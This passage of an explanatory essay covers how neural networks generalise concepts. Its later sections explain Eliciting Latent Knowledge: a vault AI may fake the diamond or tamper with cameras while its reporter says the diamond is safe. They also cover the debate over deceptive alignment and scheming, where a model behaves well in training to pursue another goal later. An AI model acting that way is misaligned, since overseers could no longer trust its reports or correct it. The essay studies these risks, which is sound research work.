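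Shape and texture may be close to this situation on ImageNet. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a shape rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than a texture rule but saves only 0.001 bits per photograph. The network would need two million photographs, more than ImageNet contains, for the savings to make up for the longer description. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data can reduce the number of bits needed to describe a complex rule. This could help explain why DINOv2 and CLIP favour shape, although the experiment did not test pretrained networks.

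### Learning from patterns people cannot see

People can see an elephant's skin and outline, but they can't see the faint pattern that, when added to a photo of a panda, made a classifier label it a gibbon. Researchers call pictures altered this way adversarial examples, and they call the patterns non-robust features because a tiny change to the pixels can add or remove them.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested an alternative explanation for why networks respond to these patterns. Many researchers had first assumed that the networks had memorised accidents in their training data. Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten categories and randomly chose a new category for each. They then altered the pixels faintly until a trained classifier assigned the photograph to the new category, and changed the label to match. A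 picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although people would still see a dog.

The researchers trained a new network from scratch on these pictures, most of which look mislabelled to a person. On ordinary photographs with their ordinary labels, the network was right about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and about 95 per cent after normal training. Because the new labels had been chosen at random, the visible objects should have been almost useless for predicting them. The network must have learned mostly from the faint patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

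In a stricter version, all pictures from the same category got the same wrong label, so every dog, for example, was labelled a horse. A network that learned from the visible objects would call ordinary dogs horses, but the trained network classified about 44 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. Gabriel Goh later found that some visible information had leaked into the random version but not into the stricter one, so the stricter result is more convincing.

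Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks on pictures without the non-robust features. Buckner recounts that these networks were harder to fool but less accurate on natural photographs. Non-robust features also help explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, and even produces the same wrong label. Two networks trained on photographs that contain the same useful features should both respond to them.

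Later work limits this conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer between networks, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. So some of a network's odd responses seem to be plain errors. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns were much less useful to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of pictures.

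People may be able to see these patterns to some extent. Buckner describes an experiment in which altered pictures misled people who saw them only briefly. In another, people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, many of which seemed meaningless, and did better than chance on most of the images.

### Real features or artifacts?

In Goodman's original riddle, the predicate that people find natural is also the one they expect to succeed. Buckner argues that non-robust features deepen the riddle because learners can successfully project them to new photographs, the usual test of a useful predicate, even though people do not find them natural. If that is right, being unnatural is no longer a good reason to expect a predicate to fail.

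Buckner gives protein folding as a case where such features could matter. The AI system AlphaFold predicted protein shapes much better than earlier methods based on principles scientists understood. Buckner speculates that systems like it may succeed by detecting complex patterns spread across a whole protein. Science might then predict better by relying on such patterns, but people would understand less about why the predictions work.

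A feature can be real even if people cannot see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us, and those contrasts can affect which mate a bird chooses. Similarly, a network could be detecting a real difference between pandas and gibbons that human eyes miss.

But Buckner warns that some useful patterns are artifacts of the method of observation rather than real features of the object. A lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light came from, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. Similarly, when a sum of smooth waves approximates a function with a sudden jump, it overshoots beside the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot marks where the jump is, even though the sum's values there are wrong.

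Buckner proposes several ways to tell the two apart. Researchers could trace which design choices produce a pattern, as they did for the checkerboards that once appeared in computer-generated images. They could check whether very different methods find the same pattern. They could also change the pattern and see what else changes. For example, if changing a supposed feature of a protein changes how the protein folds, the feature is probably real.

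The evidence from different methods is mixed. Adversarial examples often transfer between networks of different designs, which suggests that the networks detect something in the photographs. But those networks usually share a training method, and Li's results suggest that the patterns matter less under other methods. This points towards artifacts, but not conclusively, because training without labels does less to reward learning a faint pattern that is mainly useful for predicting labels.

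### When is the network wrong?

The picture of the cat with an elephant's skin has no correct label, because it shows no real animal. A network that answers "elephant" has extended the label differently from most people. That is a mistake only if the people who trained the network meant the label to depend on shape, and nothing in the training photographs indicated that they did.

The altered panda is different because the original photograph showed a real panda, so "gibbon" is wrong however the network arrived at it. What we can infer from the error about the network's concept depends on what the pattern is.

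If the pattern is a real feature of gibbons, the network has learned a genuine regularity and is fooled because someone has faked the pattern. A person who mistakes a good waxwork for a living man makes a similar error, and we don't conclude that their concept of a man is defective. The network's concept still isn't the one its trainers had in mind. Retraining the network to ignore the pattern would bring its concept closer to the human one, but would also discard real information about gibbons.

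If the pattern is an artifact of the camera or of the network's own processing, the network treats that artifact as a property of the animal. Its concept is then faulty even when its answers are right, and those answers could become unreliable when the camera or the processing changes. High accuracy on ordinary test photographs cannot rule this out, because they usually come from the same kinds of camera as the training set. A better test would be to photograph the same animals with different equipment and check whether the pattern is still there.

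## Do separately trained networks arrive at human concepts?

The best general argument for expecting networks to share human concepts is that the world makes some distinctions useful to almost any learner. Separately trained systems should therefore learn these distinctions, whatever their language or design. Lewis's idea of natural properties supports the same expectation, but he did not explain how a learner would find them.

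### Information that survives at a distance

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has tried to supply such an account. According to his blog post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, the information about a physical system that matters far away from it is usually much smaller than a full description. He proposes that these short summaries are the concepts people normally use, and that a wide variety of learners will arrive at approximately the same ones.

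In a turning gear, for example, all the atoms are jiggling, but only the gear's rotation makes much difference to the rest of the machine. As *Abstractions as Redundant Information* explains, this kind of information appears in many places, so an observer can work out the rotation from any chunk of the metal. Once the observer knows the rotation, the jiggling in one chunk gives no information about the jiggling in a distant one.

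*The Telephone Theorem* describes how the other details get lost. Heat from a toaster affects a distant thermometer only through the layers of air between them, like a message in a game of telephone. In the limit of many layers, the only information that arrives is what every layer passes on perfectly. In a closed box of gas, where the layers are successive moments in time, the total energy survives because it is conserved, while the positions of individual molecules soon become useless for prediction.

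In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove conditions under which one learner can be sure that its concepts translate into another's. Two ideal learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations and divide them into the same parts, but each explains them with its own hidden variables. Suppose the parts are small patches of a picture of a bicycle, and Alice's variable is the bicycle's colour. The colour is a natural latent if any single patch reveals it and if, given the colour, one patch gives no further information about another.

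When Alice's variable meets both conditions, Bob's variables determine it, provided they too account for everything the patches have in common. The patches share the colour, so Bob's variables must contain it. Alice can be sure of a translation only if each patch alone reveals her variable, because Bob might use just the first patch as his variable, or just the second. If both learners use natural latents, each can translate the other's exactly.

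This is a substantial result about ideal learners, and it still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. But some sets of observations have no natural latent, and the theorem does not show that everyday concepts are natural latents or that trained networks use natural latents.

### What the theorem implies for green

We can apply the theorem to the gemstones by treating patches of one stone as the observations. If the patches record colour without a date, and the stones come from both before and after T, green is a natural latent and grue is not. A green patch does not reveal whether the stone is grue. Knowing only that the stone is grue also leaves open whether it is an early green one or a late blue one, so one patch still helps predict the next. This is a better argument for green than a comparison of formula lengths because it does not depend on anyone's vocabulary.

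If the patches had recorded grue instead of colour, grue would have been the natural latent. If every patch has a date, the natural latent is colour and date together, which carries the same information as grue and date together. The theorem therefore identifies the information but doesn't determine which label a learner will extend to new cases.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions. If Alice expects emeralds after T to be green and Bob expects them to be blue, the theorem covers only the emeralds from before T. For those emeralds, green and grue are equally natural and translate into each other perfectly.

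A reply in the discussion of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, evidently by Wentworth, makes the stronger claim that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so none is arbitrarily close to another. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, but two people who do have one will not have slightly different natural concepts of it. Otherwise, the reply argues, nobody could learn what a word means from a few examples.

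That is a conjecture, and the approximate version of the theorem allows for variables that differ slightly. It treats two variables as almost equivalent if knowing one leaves little uncertainty about the other. Two yes-or-no variables that differ in one case in a thousand can leave about 0.011 bits of uncertainty, out of a possible 1 bit. They would count as almost equivalent under all but a very strict threshold, even if every case where they differed were a stone from after T.

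Other commenters doubted that useful summaries are unique. Traditional Polynesian navigators track a voyage by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this method, and the navigators found maps drawn from above just as hard to understand, although both systems work for crossing the same ocean. Another commenter thought "justice" less likely to be natural than "tree", because it probably depends on human social instincts as well as on the thing it describes. The hypothesis seems most plausible for concepts like trees and gears.

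### Comparing neighbours

Researchers usually test for convergence by checking whether two networks treat the same items as similar. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called the input's representation, and two inputs count as similar if their lists are similar. Researchers compare these similarities rather than the numbers themselves because the same position in the list means different things in different networks.

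Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared vision networks with language models trained only on text, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision network and the ten captions most similar to its caption according to a language model. The score is the average share of the ten pictures whose captions are also among the ten captions. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

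Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's ideal forms. They found that among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations more like those of vision networks.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and that larger networks are better at finding the best of them. It also suggests that deep networks' bias toward simple functions narrows the choice further, especially in larger networks. This assumes that the same functions are simple for different networks, but the experiments with input codes and activation functions showed that simplicity can differ between networks.

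Huh and colleagues also prove convergence for an idealised case. They consider learners that set the similarity of two observations to the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than chance predicts. If pictures and text both record every event without losing information, the frequencies are the same in both, so the similarities are too. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a related theorem for JEPAs, a newer family of training methods. If both media depict the same world, and the training pairs relate the same states of it, the representations learned from each are the same apart from a rotation.

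Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, so neither theorem applies directly. The idea still works well for colour. Huh and colleagues calculated how similar colours are from how often they occur together in photographs, and compared the results with similarities from language models. Both sets of similarities roughly reproduced the layout of colours in human perception.

The scores for pictures and captions reached only 0.16, which means fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

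### How far the agreement goes

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks produce more chance similarity on global measures, which compare all the items at once. Deeper networks have more layers to compare, so the best-matching pair of layers scores higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions and counting only agreement above the level produced by the shuffled captions.

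The correlation between agreement and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a common global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure also differ in what they compare, so the contrast is not simply between local and global agreement.

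An item's nearest neighbours depend on the size of the collection. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be almost any other vehicle. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*. With so many pictures, a vision network might match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model might match its caption to one about the same model of car.

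| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 items | Score with 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| Nearest 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still had agreement scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language networks also held steady when the researchers compared the nearest 1 per cent of items instead of a fixed number. Vision and language networks therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the members differently. More detailed captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

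Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of the fall to scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are much closer together. Koepke and colleagues would accept this, since they take full convergence to require agreement at that finer scale, so the dispute is partly over how much agreement counts as convergence. Shi and colleagues also found that the global trend can disappear when the correction is applied to the best score over all layers. At a fixed layer, the trend kept its direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

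Better captions somewhat strengthen the evidence that language and vision networks agree. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports agreement scores above 0.3 between the two kinds of network on collections with human-written captions, compared with about 0.5 for two networks of the same kind. Koepke and colleagues had found that recent language models no longer followed the trend towards greater agreement with vision. The trend returned with long, detailed captions, and agreement correlated with performance on two tests of knowledge (0.66 and 0.73) but not significantly with performance on a test of mathematics.

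Similar designs can also make networks look alike. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a global measure of similarity, higher than the 0.612 of trained ones, which is a good reason to distrust raw scores between language models. Similar design can hardly explain why representations of pictures and captions agree, because nothing in an untrained network connects the two.

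It is harder to rule out that networks agree because their training data comes from people. People took the photographs, wrote the captions and decided what was worth recording. Huh and colleagues add that researchers may favour designs that behave like people. Networks could therefore converge on human concepts even if not every learner would find them.

### Comparisons with people

Networks that agree with each other often agree with people too, though this is not guaranteed. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision and language models share subtle distinctions that fit human judgments.

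In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, Meta's LLaMA3-70B gave the exact word 89 per cent of the time. The similarities between its internal representations correlated at 0.776 with people's ratings of pairs of concepts, compared with 0.464 for an older method that assigns each word one fixed list of numbers.

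The same representations predicted which of three pictured objects people would call the odd one out 52 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. People agree with each other on these choices only about two thirds of the time, so the model's accuracy was a little over halfway between chance and human agreement. Because the model learned from human text, this result cannot show whether the match with human judgments came from the world or from the text.

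*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring how people and networks extend a concept. In one task, 91 people decided which of two dinosaurs would like each of 120 pictures, and learned from feedback that one dinosaur liked, for example, metallic things. No picture appeared twice. For each of 86 networks, the researchers trained a simple linear rule on the network's representations of the pictures the person had already seen, then used it to predict the person's next choice.

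Almost all the networks beat chance, and the seven best were versions of CLIP. Some predicted people's choices better than the features that defined the task, although those features came from human similarity judgments. Training with captions gave better predictions than training on pictures alone, even when the pictures and the architecture were the same. People and the best networks thus extended these categories in similar ways, at least to new pictures from the same database.

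In *Nature* in 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues reported that vision networks systematically miss some of the levels of similarity in human concepts. People judge two breeds of dog to be very similar, and a dog and a bird to be less similar but still both animals. The researchers trained one model to imitate human odd-one-out choices, then used the similarities it computed to retrain other vision networks. The retrained networks matched people better at several levels and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of data.

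So ordinary training alone had not produced the human arrangement, and adding human judgments helped. The benefit may depend on the method, since Demircan and colleagues had tested three earlier sets of networks adjusted to be more human-like and found no consistent improvement in predicting people's choices.

### Adding by rotation

In arithmetic, a network can share a human concept without using anything like the usual human method. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published a study of a small transformer trained to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 gives 7. Its training set contained about 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, and after long training it got nearly all the others right.

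The researchers worked out the network's method from its weights. The network converts each number a into angles of 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k, and stores their sines and cosines. It then uses identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y to get the sine and cosine of the combined angle, 2πk(a + b)/113. It scores each possible answer c by summing cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the values of k.

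Several values of k are needed to make the correct answer stand out. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score 0.998. With k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, the correct answer scores 5 and the numbers next to it score about −2.

In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three medium-sized language models use a similar method to add numbers below 100. The models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix. One part of the representation grows steadily with the number, while others move around circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 tracks the last digit. Altering these parts changed the models' answers.

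The small network adds using cosines, whereas schoolchildren carry digits from column to column. But its answers match ordinary clock addition on nearly every possible sum, so its concept has the same extension as the human one. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that small changes to the settings can lead networks to use a different procedure for the same sums.

The philosopher Saul Kripke invented an arithmetical counterpart to grue called "quus". It gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their past answers fit both plus and quus. The rotation method treats every pair of numbers alike, so a switch at 57 would need an additional mechanism.

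A language model's concept of addition could still have a limit that people would find arbitrary. Llama 3 represents any number up to 999 as a single symbol and splits longer ones into pieces, so a method of adding that works on single symbols may not work for numbers from 1,000 up.

### Agreement on average and disagreement at the boundary

Two networks can have very similar representations and still give different answers. Suppose they arrange 1,024 items identically, except that one network puts ten of them somewhere completely different. Those ten items would have no neighbours in common across the two networks, and a few other items' neighbour lists would change slightly, but the overall similarity score would still be about 0.97. Real scores for vision and language are so much lower that a disagreement over ten items would be impossible to notice.

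Averages can also hide larger differences. In Qiu and Leong's experiment, children and a network both did well on most categories when they had all six labels. But when the example pairs differed in several ways at once, children scored 48 per cent on categories defined by size, while the network scored 100 per cent.

These studies, like most tests of networks, use items from the same kinds of source as the training data, so they could also miss the difference between a network that would extend green and one that would extend grue. The two networks could have identical neighbours for every stone from before T and get a perfect score. A larger collection of the same kind would make the comparison finer, but it would still contain no stones from after T.

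Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises against the Platonic hypothesis. Suppose something inside a network becomes active when a horse appears, but also when a cow appears on a dark night. It could represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent "horse, or cow on a dark night" and always be right. Finding the same activity in a second network does not show which it represents, because that network may also respond to the cow. The paper recommends studying how a system uses its representations in tasks. For the gemstones, that would mean giving both networks the same labelled stones from before T and comparing their answers for the emerald from 2031.

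## A model trained to report the truth: two rules that fit the same answers

Engineers face a version of the disjunction problem when they train a model to report facts they cannot always check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault.

One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good. To predict such a video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering internally. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. They want to train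 a second output, the reporter, that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

People can label only the cases they understand. The trainers could therefore train the reporter on cases where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. But they need the reporter's answers later, when a stronger AI may tamper in ways nobody can detect.

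### The translator and the simulator

At least two rules fit all the training answers. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" or "out of the country". The translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks which description they match.

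The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | Safe | Safe |
| Open theft | Empty pedestal | Not safe | Not safe |
| Theft behind a crude fake screen | Diamond on a torn screen | Not safe | Not safe |
| Theft with undetectable tampering | Diamond | Not safe | Safe |

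Only the first three cases can appear in training with reliable labels.

Better data would help up to a point. A person could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and label the results knowing what really happened. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would then get some answers wrong. But a reporter that simulated an ideal observer, who checks for every trick a person might think of, would fit the new labels as well as the translator does. It would give wrong answers only when the tampering relied on something no person knows, such as an undiscovered way to corrupt a memory chip.

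### When translation takes more bits

One proposal is to penalise complexity, for instance with weight decay, so that training favours the simpler reporter. This seems at first to help the translator, because the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason from what they see to answer even one question, while the translator needs only a definition of "the diamond is safe" in the predictor's terms.

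The counterexample is a predictor whose concepts are far from human ones, such as one that represents the world through low-level physics. The translator then has to build "diamond" and "vault" out of molecules, atoms or fields, so its description gets longer with each extra layer, while the simulator's model of a person stays the same length. These bit counts are invented, but they show how a preference for shorter descriptions can shift from the translator to the simulator.

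| What the predictor represents | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) | Shorter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 1,000 | 20,000 | Translator |
| Molecules | 12,000 | 20,000 | Translator |
| Quantum fields | 45,000 | 20,000 | Simulator |

If each extra bit halves a rule's prior probability, a difference of 20 bits makes the shorter rule about a million times as likely. The choice between the rules would therefore change suddenly as the translation's length passed 20,000 bits.

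The simulator could also be much shorter than the table assumes. A predictor that forecasts human behavior already contains some model of people, and the reporter could reuse it. If connecting to that model took 3,000 bits, the simulator would win in the second row too. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this possibility aside because they think the simulator can win without reusing the model.

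They give a more exact example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The predictor tracks individual cells. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they explain this with objects, such as one that "moves diagonally at speed 1". To translate a question about an object, the reporter needs the exact pattern of cells that makes it up, so the length of the translation grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the description of how the object behaves grows more slowly. For large enough objects, simulating the people is therefore simpler than translating, even though the predictor's own laws fit in one sentence.

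This assumes that the large patterns have no short description, but a regular pattern would have one. Christiano and colleagues also concede that the physics example is unrealistic and that the real world has only finite complexity. They worry more about messy differences between a network's concepts and people's. Evidence that separately trained networks share many broad categories with people suggests that translating "diamond" might be simple, but it is weak evidence about unusual cases such as a sophisticated fake.

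### Mistakes in the labels

So far both rules have fitted the labels perfectly. But if people sometimes mislabel cases, only the simulator can predict the mistakes.

The formula from the colour and digit experiments, L + N × D, gives the size of this effect. Suppose one label in 1,000 is wrong and the simulator predicts every error. The translator then needs about 0.0114 extra bits per label. In the first row of the table, the simulator is 19,000 bits longer, so it has the lower total after about 1.7 million labels. A simplicity bias can still favour the translator when some labels are wrong, but a large enough training set will reverse that.

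In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study ideal agents, which always choose the best available answer. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every such agent ends up reporting the evaluator's opinion. They also prove that training may produce the simulator even with perfect labels, if the evaluator would err on some case outside the training data and the training method does not distinguish between agents that do equally well in training.

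In one example, a network learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the network could learn either "correct" or "what the engineer would call correct". These rules give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The second theorem shows that the simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. Real training methods usually favour some functions over others, as the experiments with seven-bit inputs showed, so the likelihood depends on their biases. The theorem also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Translation between their descriptions would then be short, and a preference for short rules might well favour honest answers.

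### Penalties other than length

A penalty on computing time might favour the translator, which can use what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to repeat the inference from the evidence for each question. But a person's model of the world has a fixed size, so if the predictor's model has 10¹³ parts, even a simple check of many of them could take longer than simulating the person. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less conclusive than the others, because hard enough training questions might still favour the translator.

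Another penalty targets reporters that answer only after the predictor has computed the video, which is its last step. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and only later decides whether to steal it. Once the camera has been tampered with, the predictor can already determine that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter penalized for answering late could output "safe" at that point.

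The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers a reward for answers that vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator can also get this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find consistent with the video.

### Belief is an ordinary concept

The unwanted rule in the vault example is easy to state, because people often think about what someone else would believe, as when they plan a surprise party. Of the three kinds of rival concept, the simulator uses the ordinary kind, like "polished", so a bias against arbitrary boundaries does not exclude it.

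As with green and grue, either rule can look like the one with the exception, depending on how it is described. The rule of reporting what observers believe looks grue-like if its "safe" answer is described as "safe, or stolen in a way that people cannot detect". The translator's rule looks grue-like if the honest answer is described as "what observers believe, except when somebody has fooled them".

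Learning more human concepts does not settle which rule is simpler either. It should shorten the translation of "diamond", but a network that learns from human text also gets much practice at predicting what people will say and believe.

### Experiments on truth and opinion

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) bears indirectly on the choice between the two rules. Its method uses no human labels. It searches for a logically consistent set of labels, each of which the model can predict from the others. On a task where the model was much better than people, the method reached 80 per cent accuracy, the same as with correct labels, while five human annotators reached about 60 per cent. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did not bring out its full ability. So a model can give better answers than its human judges if its training does not depend on their judgments.

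The method finds whichever concept is most salient to the model, which may not be the truth. When the researchers defined a good poem as one containing the word "sun", the method failed to find this preference.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when something else is more salient than the truth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. They compared several ways of getting the model's judgment, including prompts and linear rules fitted to its internal signals. They fitted one of these rules using labelled examples of an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, as in the plan to train the vault's reporter on easy cases.

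Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual correctness.

These results show that an opinion in the prompt can compete with correctness. But the character's opinion was added explicitly to the prompt, so the model did not have to work out what an observer would conclude from misleading evidence. A direct test would train a reporter on cases where the evidence is sound, then show it cases where the model can detect a deception that the labellers cannot.

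*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling the model during training how good its evaluator is, then asking for the answers an ideal evaluator would accept. This gives the model a trend, but the model has to extend it beyond any evaluator in its training data, and more than one extension could fit that data.

### Does simplicity favour the intended goal?

Researchers disagree about a similar choice between goals. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2022) considers a model that pursues some other goal and behaves well in training only because this helps it pursue that goal later. It would behave the same way in training as a model with the intended goal, so which of the two training produces would depend on inductive biases.

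Hubinger divides a model into its knowledge of the world, its planning procedure and its goal, and assumes that only the goal's length differs between models. A pointer to where the model already represents what the trainers want is shorter than a full description of what they want. But almost any long-term goal would motivate the deceptive model to behave well, so its goal can be shorter still.

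In the comments, Robert Kirk objected that the deceptive model also has to represent the trainers' goal, or it could not imitate a model that shares it. An honest model could use the same representation as its goal and be about the same length. This is a good objection to the claimed difference in length, but it doesn't address Hubinger's other difficulty, that a pointer can easily pick out the wrong thing, such as whatever a particular person says. The vault's reporter has this difficulty too, since it could point to either "the diamond is safe" or "people think the diamond is safe".

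Another exchange was about how much people and networks have in common. Hubinger had described networks that learn to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. When the colours are swapped, these networks sort by colour rather than by shape. Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, replied that such preferences come more from data. He argued that image classifiers favour texture because their training pictures are usually small crops, which preserve texture but cut up shapes, and that larger crops lead them to use shape.

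Hubinger answered that data and inductive bias both matter, and that people and networks must share much of their simplicity bias because both generalise well. But he argued that sharing even 99 per cent of their biases, an illustrative figure, would not be enough to give a network the intended goal. The vault example supports his point, since two learners that both prefer short rules can still choose different ones if their internal concepts make different rules short.

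Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack a related argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, that training is more likely to produce a schemer because many more goals would lead a model to scheme than to behave well honestly. They reply that, by the same reasoning, networks would never generalise. In their example, a network learns four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though nearly all the functions that fit those 992 fail on the rest.

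They argue that it is a mistake to give every possibility equal weight, because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. This objection defeats an argument that only counts goals, for much the same reason that equal weights weaken the no-free-lunch theorems. Carlsmith also makes a looser argument, claiming only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, and they think the same objection works against it.

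A later post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, states the general argument more carefully. If there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. There is such a reason in the case of addition, so the dispute is about whether training also provides one for goals. Other critics replied that researchers had to develop methods to avoid overfitting, and that nobody has yet developed methods to avoid scheming.

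Belrose and Pope argue that spectral bias leads networks to favour slowly varying functions, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it can get away with it. This is some evidence against scheming, but not against the human simulator, which follows the same procedure before and after the tampering. If we look only at the video, the honest reporter's answer changes while the picture stays the same. But the tampering might be a large change in the predictor's internal state, so which rule is smoother depends on how the reporter's input is encoded.

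*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* also questions whether a system has a precise inner goal at all. It discusses Jerry Fodor's version of the disjunction problem, in which a frog could be snapping at flies or at small black dots, which are usually flies. The paper argues that this question doesn't need an answer as long as the frog behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. That is reasonable when the answer doesn't affect which situations arise. In the vault it does, because the system searches for actions that will get a good report. If the reporter is a human simulator, successful tampering gets a good report, so the search can lead to the cases where the two rules disagree.
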